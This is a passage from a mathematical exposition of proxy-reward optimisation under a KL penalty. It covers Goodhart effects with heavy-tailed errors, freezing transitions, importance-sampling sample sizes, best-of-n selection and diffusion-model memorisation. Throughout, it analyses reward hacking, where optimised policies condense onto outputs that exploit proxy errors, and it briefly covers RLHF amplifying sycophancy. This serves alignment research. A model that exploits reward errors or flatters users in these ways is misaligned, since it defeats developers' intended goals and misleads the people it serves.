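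Kwa and colleagues also remark that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, not a unique optimum. Training dynamics determine which policy results, and they consider it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow without limit, in which case V might grow too. On a finite set of outputs the optimum is unique, and in the heavy-tailed example it has a high KL divergence. At λ = 50, the policy that puts a probability of 0.001 on an output with a reward of 10,000 raises the objective (reward minus λ times KL) by about 5, while putting all the probability on that output raises it by about 5,000.

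The low-KL policies become optimal when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust λ to keep it near a target, a procedure that Kwa and colleagues attribute to Ziegler and others. With a target of 10 nats in the heavy-tailed example, the optimal policy puts about a tenth of its probability on the outputs with the largest errors and leaves the rest of the distribution almost unchanged. Its average proxy reward is about 1,000 and its average V is about zero. Meeting this target by adjusting λ would keep λ within a few per cent of 100, where the jump occurs. In the Gaussian example, the optimal policy with the same target has an average V of 3.2. Kwa and colleagues also expect V to be near zero under a KL cap with heavy-tailed error, based on a toy model in which a policy chooses how often and how severely to exploit the error.

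Limiting the Rényi divergence instead of KL helps in this example. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite for tails like exp(−x^θ) with θ below 1, while a limit on KL does not. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of Σ π(y)²/π0(y), and it penalizes large probability ratios much more strongly than KL does. Putting a probability of 0.001 on one output out of e¹⁰⁰ gives a Rényi divergence of 86 nats, compared with a KL of 0.09 nats. In the heavy-tailed example, the distribution with the highest proxy reward within 1 nat of Rényi divergence has an average V of about 0.3, a modest gain, but no λ gives more than 0.01 under a KL penalty.

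The distinction between light and heavy tails also matters when a policy samples from the base distribution and keeps only outputs with U above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V returns to its base value as the threshold rises. If X instead has a tail lighter than every exponential and V is unbounded, the average V goes to infinity.

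### Errors that depend on the true value

Theorem 4 relies on independence, which Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate. They also warn that weaker assumptions that seem sufficient often fail, and a footnote gives an example. V is a standard Gaussian, and the error X is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero for every V, so the proxy U is unbiased. But almost all outputs with very high U have V between −1 and 1, because large errors there are much more likely than large values of V.

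As the threshold on U rises, the average V tends to 1, not to zero as given in the footnote. Within the interval, an output with a higher V needs a smaller error to reach the threshold, and at high thresholds this overwhelmingly favours the upper end. The example's point still holds, since V stays bounded while U grows. With e¹⁰⁰ outputs, the tilted policy freezes at λ = 0.14 with an average V of about 0.8 and an error of about 28, while the best V available is 14.

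Dependence between V and X can also make optimization lower V instead of raising it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study jointly Gaussian V and X with covariance c. Among outputs with U above a high threshold m, the average V is approximately m(σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c). For the tilted policy above the freezing point, the average V is (σ_V² + c)/λ. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that V has a larger variance than X, which guarantees that σ_V² + c is positive. Without this assumption, σ_V² + c can be negative, and the average V then falls from the start as λ decreases.

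In the following examples, σ_V = 1 and U has variance 2, so the policies have the same freezing point of 0.1, the same KL divergence of about 100 nats and the same mean participation ratio at every λ. The examples differ only in σ_X and in the correlation between V and X.

| σ_X | Correlation of V and X | Average V below the freezing point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |
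| 2 | −0.75 | −5 |
| 2.41 | −1 | −14.1 |

Measuring how concentrated these policies are would not distinguish them. For Gaussian V and U, the average V below the freezing point equals the best available V times the correlation between V and U under the base policy. Estimating that correlation requires measurements of V.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, among outputs above a high threshold, the correlation between U and V tends to zero, whatever the covariance c. They call this benign Goodhart when V keeps growing. Something similar happens in the frozen phase, where the sampled outputs all have nearly the same U. In the second row of the table, the average V is 10, but a developer who sampled from the frozen policy could learn almost nothing from U about which outputs are better.

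El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimization of the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They found that which form occurs depends on the error's tail. The heavy-tailed example above is weak, since the average V returns to its base value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form, in which V is exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be large when V is small. As the threshold on U rises, the average V goes to zero, its minimum.

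They find that V falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because errors above a given threshold are then rarer. The usual lesson about heavy tails seems to suggest the opposite. In their example, the average V among outputs with an error above some level exactly equals the probability of an error above that level. The output with the largest of M errors therefore has a V of order 1/M, whatever the exponent of the power law. A policy that condenses onto this output loses nearly all of its initial true value.

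### Falling true value without condensation

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an identity that holds for every kind of dependence. For any bounded quantity, its average under the tilted policy minus its average under the base policy equals its covariance with exp(U/λ) under the base policy, divided by Z. They use the identity to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but it also applies to V on a finite set of outputs. For large λ, the change in V is approximately the covariance of V and U divided by λ. As λ falls, the outputs with the highest U get more weight, so a few rare ones can reverse the sign of the change.

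A small example shows the reversal. Ninety per cent of outputs have V = 0 and U = 0, ten per cent have V = 1 and U = 1, and one in a million has V = −1 and U = 2. The average V is 0.1 under the base policy, rises to 0.97 at λ = 0.15, falls to zero at λ = 0.087, and is almost −1 at λ = 0.05. If there are e¹⁰⁰ outputs, the policy never condenses onto a few of them, because the group with V = −1 contains more than 10³⁷ outputs, all equally probable.

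*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways true reward can respond to stronger optimization of a proxy: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate decline. Its theorem states that no other shape is possible for a broad class of methods, including exponential tilting, when the true reward is bounded. This is correct if the average V, as a function of U, has at most one peak or trough. Otherwise the average V can change direction several times as λ shrinks. Take four outputs with U equal to 0, 1, 2 and 3, base probabilities in the ratio 1 : e⁻¹⁰ : e⁻³⁰ : e⁻⁶⁰, and V equal to 0, 1, 0 and 1. The average V is 0.99 at λ = 1/15, 0.01 at λ = 1/25 and 0.99 again at λ = 1/35. A developer who stopped weakening the penalty at the first decline would miss the recovery, and a good result at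 one λ would not guarantee that a slightly smaller λ was safe.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* analyzes a model in which the proxy is wrong only on rare outputs. For good outputs, the true value and proxy reward are both 0. K bad outputs, with a small total base probability ε, have a true value of −1 but a positive proxy reward γ. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the proxy looks accurate on samples from the base policy, with a mean squared error of 0.002. The tilted policy produces a bad output 1 per cent of the time at λ = 0.2, half of the time at λ = 0.072, and 96 per cent of the time at λ = 0.05. If K is a million, each bad output still has a probability below one in a million.

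Limiting the rewards can prevent condensation without restoring V. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but that clipping can misrepresent what developers want. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, has no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the clipping limits. If developers clip U at 20 in the heavy-tailed example, about 1.1 per cent of outputs tie for the highest reward, so the policy never condenses and its KL divergence levels off at 4.5 nats. Its average V is then 0.11, while a policy that optimized V directly could reach 3.0 with the same KL divergence.

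Correcting the proxy's errors one by one can even produce condensation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* considers developers who obtain true labels for some outputs and use those labels in place of the proxy reward. If they sample the outputs to label from the base policy, they seldom encounter the bad ones, and the paper proves that even on the order of K/ε labels are likely to leave several bad outputs uncorrected. Suppose 20 of the million bad outputs remain, with a combined base probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸. At λ = 0.05 the policy almost never produces them, but at λ = 0.02 it puts 99.9 per cent of its probability on them. The paper proposes sampling the outputs to label from a distribution that gives extra weight to outputs that optimization could make probable. In this model, that reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 1/ε, to about 2K log K.

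## Condensation in finite samples

The freezing point σ/√(2 log M) assumes a policy that can weigh all M outputs against one another. A developer can draw and score only a limited number of them. The simplest way to imitate a tilted policy without training is to draw n outputs from the base policy, give each the weight exp(R/λ), divide by the sum of the weights, and pick one output at random with the resulting probabilities. If the rewards are independent and Gaussian, these n weighted outputs are themselves a random energy model, with n states in place of M. The reweighted sample therefore freezes at

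λ_c(n) = σ/√(2 log n),

which is above the policy's own freezing point whenever n is smaller than M. For n = 1,000 it is 0.27σ, and for M = e¹⁰⁰ it is 0.07σ. More samples lower it only slowly. A million samples give 0.19σ, and reaching 0.1σ takes e⁵⁰ samples, or about 5 × 10²¹.

Suppose λ is 0.15σ, which lies between the freezing points of the sample and the policy. With M = e¹⁰⁰, as in the examples below unless stated otherwise, the tilted policy spreads over about 6 × 10³³ outputs and has a mean reward of 6.7σ. The best reward in a sample of 1,000 outputs is only about 3.2σ. The weighted average reward is about 3.1σ, the participation ratio is about 0.5 on average, and one or two outputs carry most of the weight. In another sample of 1,000, different outputs would carry most of the weight. The sample has condensed but the policy has not, though a developer who saw only one such sample might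 conclude that the policy had. The participation ratio would fall to about 0.3 with a million samples and towards zero with many billions.

### How many samples reweighting needs

Statisticians call this method importance sampling. It estimates averages under a target distribution p from samples of another distribution, here π0, by weighting each sample by the ratio ρ = p/π0. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the divergence of p from π0. This holds when log ρ, for outputs drawn from p, stays close to its average, which is KL. The proof compares the sample size with a cut-off on ρ.

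1. With n = exp(KL + t) samples, ignore the outputs whose ρ exceeds exp(KL + t/2). They hold little of the probability of p if log ρ stays close to its average. The other weights are small enough for the error of the estimate to shrink like exp(−t/4).

2. With n = exp(KL − t) samples, the chance of drawing any output whose ρ exceeds exp(KL − t/2) is at most exp(−t/2). The outputs below this level hold almost none of the probability of p, so the estimate of Z comes out too low.

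They prove a matching result for the version that divides by the sum of the weights, the usual choice when Z is unknown.

For Gaussian rewards the KL divergence is σ²/(2λ²), and setting it equal to log n gives λ = σ/√(2 log n). The sample therefore freezes exactly when n falls below exp(KL), and the same holds for tails exp(−Br^δ) with δ above 1. At λ = 0.15σ the KL divergence is 22 nats, so reweighting needs about 4.5 billion samples. This threshold is sharp only on a logarithmic scale, because the standard deviation of log ρ is σ/λ, or 6.7 nats here, and adding a margin of one standard deviation multiplies the required sample size by nearly 800.

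A more traditional calculation of the required sample size uses the variance of the weights, which depends on the χ²-divergence, the average of ρ under p, minus 1. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that exp(KL) never exceeds 1 + χ² and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large, because a few rare and very large weights can dominate the variance. For Gaussian rewards, 1 + χ² equals exp(2 KL), so the variance calculation gives 2 × 10¹⁹ samples at λ = 0.15σ. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of using tosses of a fair coin to estimate averages for 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 samples, while the variance formula gives 2.8 million.

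### Effective sample size and its blind spot

Practitioners usually judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size, 1/Σ w², where the w are the normalized weights. This is the reciprocal of the sample's participation ratio. For large n it is close to n/(1 + χ²), a connection that *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes as well known. With 1,000 samples and Gaussian rewards, the effective sample size is about 370 at λ = σ and about 2 at λ = 0.15σ.

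A low value reliably indicates a poor estimate, but a high value does not guarantee a good one. With the tail exp(−√r), the freezing point is log n for a sample and log M for the policy, so the sample freezes at a lower λ, whereas in the Gaussian case it freezes at a higher λ. The Gaussian rewards in the table have σ = 1.

| | Gaussian rewards, λ = 0.15 | Tail exp(−√r), λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing point of 1,000 samples | 0.27 | 6.9 |
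| Freezing point of e¹⁰⁰ outputs | 0.07 | 100 |
| Mean reward of the tilted policy | 6.7 | about 10,000 |
| Mean reward of the reweighted sample | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Outputs that share most of the policy | about 6 × 10³³ | a few |
| Effective sample size | about 2 | about 980 |

In the right-hand column, the sample looks excellent, but its estimate is wrong by a factor of 4,000. The outputs that dominate the tilted policy are so rare that 1,000 draws contain none of them, and nothing in the sample shows that they exist.

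Chatterjee and Diaconis give a simple example of the same failure. The base distribution is uniform over N points, and the target puts about half of its probability on one of them. Until n is comparable to N, a sample of size n almost certainly misses that point, so all its weights are equal. Their diagnostic, the average share of the largest weight, also fails here. They prove that it works for Boltzmann distributions, but only if there is no first-order transition between the temperature of the samples and that of the target, which excludes the tail exp(−√r).

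They are more critical of the common practice of estimating the variance from the samples. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which this check very probably passes, whatever the two distributions are. In the coin example, the estimated error stayed small throughout while the true error was large.

### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. An output can win only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its base probability, and the KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n. If no rewards tie, the exact value follows from the rank of the output. Let u be the share of base probability on outputs with lower rewards. The winner's probability is then n·u^(n−1) times its base probability, and the average of log u over winners is −1/n, which gives

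KL = log n − 1 + 1/n.

This does not depend on the reward distribution. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats.

If the rewards are Gaussian, a tilted policy with the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000 has λ = 0.29σ. Its mean reward is 3.44σ, against 3.24σ for best-of-1,000, because the tilted policy has the highest mean reward of all policies with its KL divergence. Best-of-1,000 is more consistent, with a reward standard deviation of 0.35σ against σ for the tilted policy. Neither policy condenses. Best-of-1,000 selects a single output from each batch, but a new batch usually gives a new winner, and over many batches the winners spread over about e⁹⁴ outputs.

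Heavy tails widen the difference. With the tail exp(−√r), best-of-1,000 still has a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the base policy and reaches a mean reward of about 58. The best policy with the same KL divergence puts about 6 per cent of its probability on the few highest rewards, which gives a mean of about 600. If those rewards are errors of the proxy, best-of-n has the advantage that it can make a group of bad outputs at most n times as common as under the base policy, a limit that doesn't apply to a tilted policy.

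*ETS* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) connects the two methods. Its algorithm draws n candidates from a language model, weights each by an estimate of the average of exp(R/λ) over its possible completions, and picks one at random according to the weights. With a single selection and λ close to zero, this is best-of-n. In the paper's error bound, the term for finite n scales as exp(D/λ)/√n, where D bounds the magnitude of the reward. Keeping this term fixed therefore takes a number of candidates proportional to exp(2D/λ). With rewards between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.05, that factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. The bound covers the worst case, and actual tasks may need far fewer candidates. The algorithm can also select at several stages while the model writes an output, and each stage can add up to log n to the KL divergence, so the total can exceed log n.

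### Training in small steps

Training also works in stages, so a limit for samples from the base policy need not apply to it. After each update, the developer draws new outputs from the current policy, and these already have higher rewards. For Gaussian rewards, the KL divergence between the tilted policies at λ₁ and λ₂ is

σ²(1/λ₂ − 1/λ₁)²/2.

The divergence grows with the square of the step in 1/λ, so several small steps need far fewer samples than one large step. The policy on e¹⁰⁰ outputs is 100 nats from its base at its freezing point. If training gets there in k equal steps of 1/λ, each step covers 100/k² nats. A single step needs about e¹⁰⁰ samples, while each of four steps needs about 520. With ten steps and 1,000 samples per step, the effective sample size is about 135 at each step. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) recommends the same remedy for importance sampling,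 using a tempering scheme to reduce the divergence between the target and the sampling distribution.

This reply assumes that the learner generalizes. The learner sees a batch of 1,000 outputs, but the next policy has to raise the probability of an astronomical number of unsampled outputs. If the rewards were independent, the sampled rewards would carry no information about the others, and no learner could do this. The calculation for k steps therefore assumes a learner that can recognize high-reward outputs by their resemblance to those it has seen. The random energy model describes reweighting exactly, but in that model an output's resemblance to others does not predict its reward.

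The transition must also be continuous. With Gaussian rewards, the policy passes through every intermediate reward level as λ falls, and each level has enough outputs for the next batch to include some. With the tail exp(−√r), the ideal policy jumps from ordinary rewards to the highest ones at λ = 100, with hardly any probability ever on the rewards in between. If a training run draws a billion outputs near the base policy, the best reward among them is about 430. At λ = 50, this reward multiplies the output's weight by about 5,000, far too little to offset its rarity of roughly one in a billion. The trained policy stays close to the base, although the optimum is almost 100 nats away. Smaller steps in λ do not help, because the extreme outputs never appear in a batch. The run would begin to jump only at a λ of about 21, the logarithm of the number of samples.

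A learner that fails to find the extreme outputs can end up with a higher true value. In the earlier example with e⁴⁵⁰ outputs, the true value V is Gaussian and the error has a heavy tail on a small scale. At λ = 0.2 the ideal policy has moved to outputs with errors of about 200, and its average V is only 1.1. The largest error among a billion samples is about 0.4. A learner that can raise V gradually but never finds the large errors reaches an average V of 5, compared with 1.1 for the exact optimum of its own objective. This advantage lasts only while nothing leads the search towards the large errors, as partial exploits with moderately high rewards would. These figures come from a mathematical model, and only training runs can show how often language models are in this position.

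### Kernel density estimates

The best-tested application of the sample freezing point in machine learning is to data points instead of outputs. In a kernel density estimate at a location x, the n data points are the states of the partition sum, and the kernel width h sets the temperature. Biroli and Mézard study the limit in which the dimension d and log n grow in proportion. Differences between the log-weights then also grow in proportion to d, as the random energy model requires.

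Their condition for freezing can be interpreted using the distribution that generates the data, reweighted with the bump centred on x. The estimate at x freezes when the KL divergence of this reweighted distribution from the original equals log n, which is the criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis for a sample of size n.

The estimate has the same two thresholds as Z for random rewards. For Gaussian data with (log n)/d = 0.1, its fluctuations stop being Gaussian when the bandwidth h falls to 1.61, and it freezes at h = 1.37. In the frozen phase, the average participation ratios follow the gamma-function formula of the random energy model. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, the bandwidth that minimizes the KL divergence from the true density to the estimate always lies in the frozen phase, so even with the best h, the estimate is based on a handful of neighbours.

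Biroli and Mézard tested this prediction with 10,000 Gaussian points in 1,000 dimensions. They measured the KL divergence at 200 fresh points for a range of bandwidths and three bump shapes, and the curves agreed closely with the theory. Because the data met the theory's assumptions exactly, the test shows that the large-d formulas are accurate at this size, but not whether they hold for real data.

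### Diffusion models that reproduce their training images

Diffusion models provide a test on real data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates a new image by denoising pure noise step by step. In the forward direction, an image a becomes e^(−t)·a plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ = 1 − e^(−2t) after time t. Generation runs t backwards to zero, guided by the score, the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest.

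*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a network that learns the score of the noised training set exactly. The density is then a sum of n bumps, one around each training image, and the noise variance Δ acts as the temperature. For a noisy image made from training image a₁, the bump around a₁ contributes about e^(−d/2) to the sum, where d is the number of values in an image. The other n − 1 bumps form a random energy model. At large diffusion times t, their total is much larger than the contribution from a₁, and the noisy training set is practically indistinguishable from the noisy distribution of all possible images. Below a collapse time t_C, the bump around a₁ dominates and the score pulls the image back to a₁, so the model reproduces a training image.

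If each value in the data is Gaussian with variance v, the collapse time is

t_C = ½ log(1 + v/(n^(2/d) − 1)).

For 60,000 images with d = 3,072 (colour images of 32 by 32 pixels) and v = 1, this gives t_C = 2.5, a time at which 99 per cent of the variance is still noise. Lowering t_C to 0.1 would take more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ images. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the requirement is less extreme for them. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) finds that for data on a surface of dimension p, the required number of samples grows like e^p instead of e^d.

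Biroli and colleagues also give a criterion for data with an unknown distribution. Each noisy training image occupies a ball whose volume grows with the noise, and the collapse happens when the n balls just fill the volume of the true noisy distribution. Rearranging their formula shows that at this point a noisy image contains log n nats of information about its original. The same threshold appears in information theory, where a random code with n codewords, sent through a noisy channel, reproduces the intended output distribution only if log n exceeds the information that the output contains about the input. Merhav finds in *A Statistical-Physics Refinement of Soft Covering* that some condensation remains even above this threshold under measures that emphasize the most probable outputs.

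Biroli and colleagues first tested the formula for t_C on Gaussian mixtures with 20,000 points, where it worked well even in moderate dimensions. They then trained networks on 2,000 ImageNet images at each of two resolutions and on 200 larger images from the LSUN collection. To find when the collapse occurs, they copied a partly denoised image, continued both copies with independent noise, and recorded how often the two ended at the same training image. They also recorded the last time at which the nearest training image changed. Both measurements agreed with each other and with the predicted collapse time on all three data sets. The researchers kept the training sets this small because with more images the network could not represent the exact score. The experiments therefore confirm when the collapse happens in models that memorize, but do not show that ordinary image generators collapse.

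The argument in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* is not a rigorous proof, and *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* (2023) gives a more detailed picture, in which the weights first condense onto a small number of training images and then, at a lower noise level, onto a single one. Two papers extend the calculation to other kinds of data. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a collapse time for models that generate several types of data together, and *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that discrete data also require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

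### Why trained diffusion models seldom collapse

Under this theory, any model that learns the exact score from a realistic data set should reproduce its training images, yet large image generators mostly produce new images. The exact score is the optimum of the training objective, just as a tilted policy is the optimum of reward minus λ times KL, but training can stop well short of that optimum.

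Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured how long training takes to produce memorization. They trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale face photographs and counted a generated image as memorized if it was at least three times as close to its nearest training image as to the second nearest. With a network of four million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorization began after about 300 steps per training image, so the interval in which the model produces good new images grows in proportion to the number of training images, n. The delay persisted when every step used the whole training set, so seeing each image less often does not fully explain it. Wider networks learned and memorized sooner, by the same factor.

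Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, attribute the delay to the way diffusion models reuse their data, showing the network each training image many times with different noise. They analyzed a matrix that measures how strongly training on one noisy image changes the network's output on another. The network first learns features shared by the whole data set, which correspond to the matrix's large eigenvalues. The repeated noising adds a group of small eigenvalues tied to individual training images, and the network learns these much later. The analysis is exact for very wide networks whose parameters barely change during training, but the researchers found the same two groups in ordinary image networks. Adding a penalty aimed at the small eigenvalues reduced memorization, which is evidence that these eigenvalues cause the collapse.

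## Correlated rewards, uneven base probabilities and output length

The freezing point σ/√(2 log M) assumes that the base policy gives all M outputs the same probability, but a language model's probabilities are very uneven. Among strings of 500 letters, the tiny fraction that are readable English have nearly all the probability. If the rewards are still independent and Gaussian, the entropy H of the base policy replaces log M in the freezing point, and the mean reward keeps rising as the temperature falls below that point.

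### Outputs with different base probabilities

Let e^Σ(s) be the number of outputs whose base probability is near e^−s, so s measures an output's rarity in nats. (This s is unrelated to the log-count s(r) of the earlier sections.) Their total base probability is e^(Σ(s)−s), so Σ(s) cannot exceed s. For long texts, nearly all the probability belongs to outputs with s close to H, where Σ(s) = s. There are about e^H of these typical outputs, each with a probability of about e^−H.

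The expected number of outputs with rarity s and reward near r is exp(Σ(s) − r²/(2σ²)), and each contributes exp(r/λ − s) to Z. The logarithm of their joint contribution is

[Σ(s) − s] + [r/λ − r²/(2σ²)].

The first bracket is largest at s = H, where it is zero, and the second at r = σ²/λ. For large λ the policy therefore samples from the typical outputs of the base policy, with the same mean reward, σ²/λ, and the same KL divergence, σ²/(2λ²), as in the case of equal probabilities. This works as long as such outputs exist, which requires that H − σ²/(2λ²) is positive. The freezing point is therefore

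λ_c = σ/√(2H),

and the policy reaches it when its KL divergence from the base policy equals H.

Below λ_c, the best reward among outputs of rarity s is σ√(2Σ(s)), and the policy concentrates on a few outputs at the s that maximizes σ√(2Σ(s))/λ − s. Its KL divergence is therefore s. At this s, one more nat of rarity raises the best available reward by λ. As λ falls, a smaller gain in reward is enough to offset an extra nat of rarity, so the policy moves to rarer outputs, which are more numerous and include better ones. The weights of the best outputs again have a power-law tail, whose exponent μ is now the slope of Σ at the chosen s, and the mean participation ratio is 1 − μ.

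Suppose σ = 1, H = 100, and −log π0 of the base policy's samples is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 nats. Then there are e¹⁵⁰ outputs, and Σ(s) = 150 − (s − 200)²/200. The table compares this policy with one that starts from e¹⁰⁰ equally likely outputs. Both freeze at λ = 0.071.

| λ/λ_c | Mean reward, equal | Mean reward, uneven | KL, equal | KL, uneven | Mean Y, equal | Mean Y, uneven |
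|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 16.3 | 100 | 142 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 17.3 | 100 | 188 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With equal base probabilities, the outputs rank in the same order at every λ, so those with the most weight just below λ_c still have the most weight as λ goes to zero. Uneven base probabilities make the top outputs change as λ falls, and at λ_c/2 the top outputs are e⁴² times less likely under the base policy than its typical samples.

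In text, rare outputs far outnumber typical ones. With 27 symbols there are e¹⁶⁴⁸ strings of 500 letters, but only about e⁴⁵⁰ typical passages. If the rewards of all the strings were independent, the best typical passage would have a reward of about 30σ and the best string about 57σ, so a policy with a small enough λ would produce gibberish. Real reward models probably score gibberish differently from ordinary text, and the outcome depends on how they score it.

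The two-output example of GX-Chen and colleagues shows the same trade-off. The better output is the rarer one, and the preference flips between the two at a λ of about 0.13. In a frozen policy, similar flips occur one after another as λ falls, each towards a rarer output with a higher reward.

Developers can use the same relation to cancel the trade-off. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a threshold for good answers and a reference output z above it. They replace the reward of every output y above the threshold with R(z) + λ(log π0(z) − log π0(y)). The bonus for rarity exactly offsets the lower base probability, so every good answer is as probable as z in the tilted policy. With K good answers, the participation ratio is at most 1/K, however small λ is.

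### Length and the freezing point

In physical systems the variance of the energy grows in proportion to the entropy, which keeps the freezing temperature fixed. Merhav (2007) explains in *The Generalized Random Energy Model and its Application to the Statistical Physics* that the variance grows this way because, when each particle interacts with a limited number of neighbours, the energy is a sum of independent terms whose number is proportional to the number of particles.

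A reward model's scores usually do not grow with length, but H does, so λ_c falls like one over the square root of the length. At 0.9 nats per letter, λ_c is σ/9.5 for 50 letters, σ/30 for 500 and σ/95 for 5,000. At any fixed positive λ, the distribution over long enough texts is therefore unfrozen. If the reward is an average of many independent scores, one for each step of a solution, σ also shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps, and λ_c falls in proportion to 1/length.

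Above the freezing point, the KL divergence depends on σ and λ but not on output length. With σ = 1 and λ = 0.25, it is 8 nats whether the output is a sentence or an essay. A base entropy of 8 nats corresponds to about nine letters of English, so at this λ the policy would have condensed for questions with answers about a word long, but would be far from condensing for essays.

The formula also assumes that the base policy's samples for one prompt have similar probabilities. Suppose that half of its answers are short, with an entropy of 10 nats, and half are long, with 100 nats. The mixture has an entropy of about 56 nats, which would put λ_c at 0.095σ. But the short answers freeze among themselves at 0.22σ. Below that, their weight is concentrated on the few with the highest rewards, and their total weight grows more slowly than that of the long answers as λ falls. At λ = 0.1σ the short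 answers have less than a millionth of the probability, and the policy does not freeze until λ reaches 0.071σ, the freezing point of the long answers. In this model, weakening the penalty makes the answers longer even though the reward does not favour length, because there are more long answers to choose from.

### Differences between prompts

Each prompt has its own H and its own spread of rewards σ, so a single λ can be below one prompt's freezing point and above another's. The following table gives the mean participation ratio, in the limit of many outputs, for a set of prompts with freezing points spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15 and for a set that all have a freezing point of 0.10.

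| λ | All prompts freeze at 0.10 | Freezing points from 0.05 to 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The average over the mixture has no kink at any λ, and it rises from zero like the square of the distance below 0.15. A smooth curve of average diversity against λ is thus compatible with a sharp transition on every prompt. To look for such a transition, a developer would have to plot each prompt against its own λ/λ_c. Samples from the base policy give H, the average of −log π0, and a first estimate of σ, though that estimate assumes the rewards stay Gaussian far beyond the sampled range. Prompts with the same λ/λ_c would still differ in how concentrated they are, because the gaps between their few best rewards differ.

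### Openings and continuations

Similar texts usually get similar rewards, but the random energy model leaves out this correlation. *A generalization of the Random Energy Model which includes correlations between energies* (Derrida, 1985) introduced a model that includes such correlations and is still solvable. The configurations are the leaves of a tree. Each branch has an independent random energy, and the energy of a configuration is the sum of the energies of the branches that lead to it.

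Texts can be modeled as a two-level tree with e^S₁ openings and e^S₂ continuations of each opening, all equally likely under the base policy. The reward of a text is A + B. The opening determines A, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ₁, and each text has its own independent B with standard deviation σ₂. The rewards of two texts with the same opening have correlation σ₁²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

Derrida's solution extends his counting argument, and Merhav writes it out in full:

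1. The number of openings with A near a is about exp(S₁ − a²/(2σ₁²)). No opening has a score above σ₁√(2S₁).

2. The number of texts with A near a and B near b is about exp(S₁ + S₂ − a²/(2σ₁²) − b²/(2σ₂²)). Such texts exist if this exponent is positive and a is within the limit for openings.

3. Each of these texts has a weight of exp((a + b)/λ). If both conditions hold, the largest total weight is at a = σ₁²/λ and b = σ₂²/λ.

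4. As λ falls, a reaches the limit for openings at λ₁ = σ₁/√(2S₁). The texts themselves run out at λ₀, given by λ₀² = (σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2(S₁ + S₂)). With λ₂ = σ₂/√(2S₂), this λ₀² is a weighted average of λ₁² and λ₂², so λ₀ always lies between λ₁ and λ₂.

If λ₁ is above λ₂, there are two separate transitions. At λ₁ the policy condenses onto a few openings, while the continuations of each are still as varied as in an unfrozen policy. At λ₂ the continuations freeze too, and the policy condenses onto a few complete texts. Merhav calls the phase between the two transitions "semi-glassy". It occurs when σ₁²/S₁ > σ₂²/S₂, that is, when the opening accounts for more reward variance per nat of entropy than the continuation.

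If λ₁ is below λ₂, the texts run out before the openings do. The policy then freezes only once, at λ₀, with the same log Z as for independent rewards of the same total variance, and the few texts that keep substantial probability have different openings. Derrida interprets this as the first transition disappearing when the groups' energies are too close together.

The next table gives an example of each case. Both examples have S₁ = 10 (about 22,000 openings), S₂ = 90 and a total reward variance of 1.

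| | Opening has half of the variance | Opening has 5% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ and λ₂ | 0.158 and 0.053 | 0.050 and 0.073 |
| Openings freeze at | 0.158 | 0.071 |
| Complete texts freeze at | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| Best reward | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| λ = 0.08: two samples share an opening | 0.49 | near 0 |
| λ = 0.08: two samples are identical | near 0 | near 0 |
| λ = 0.04: two samples share an opening | 0.75 | 0.43 |
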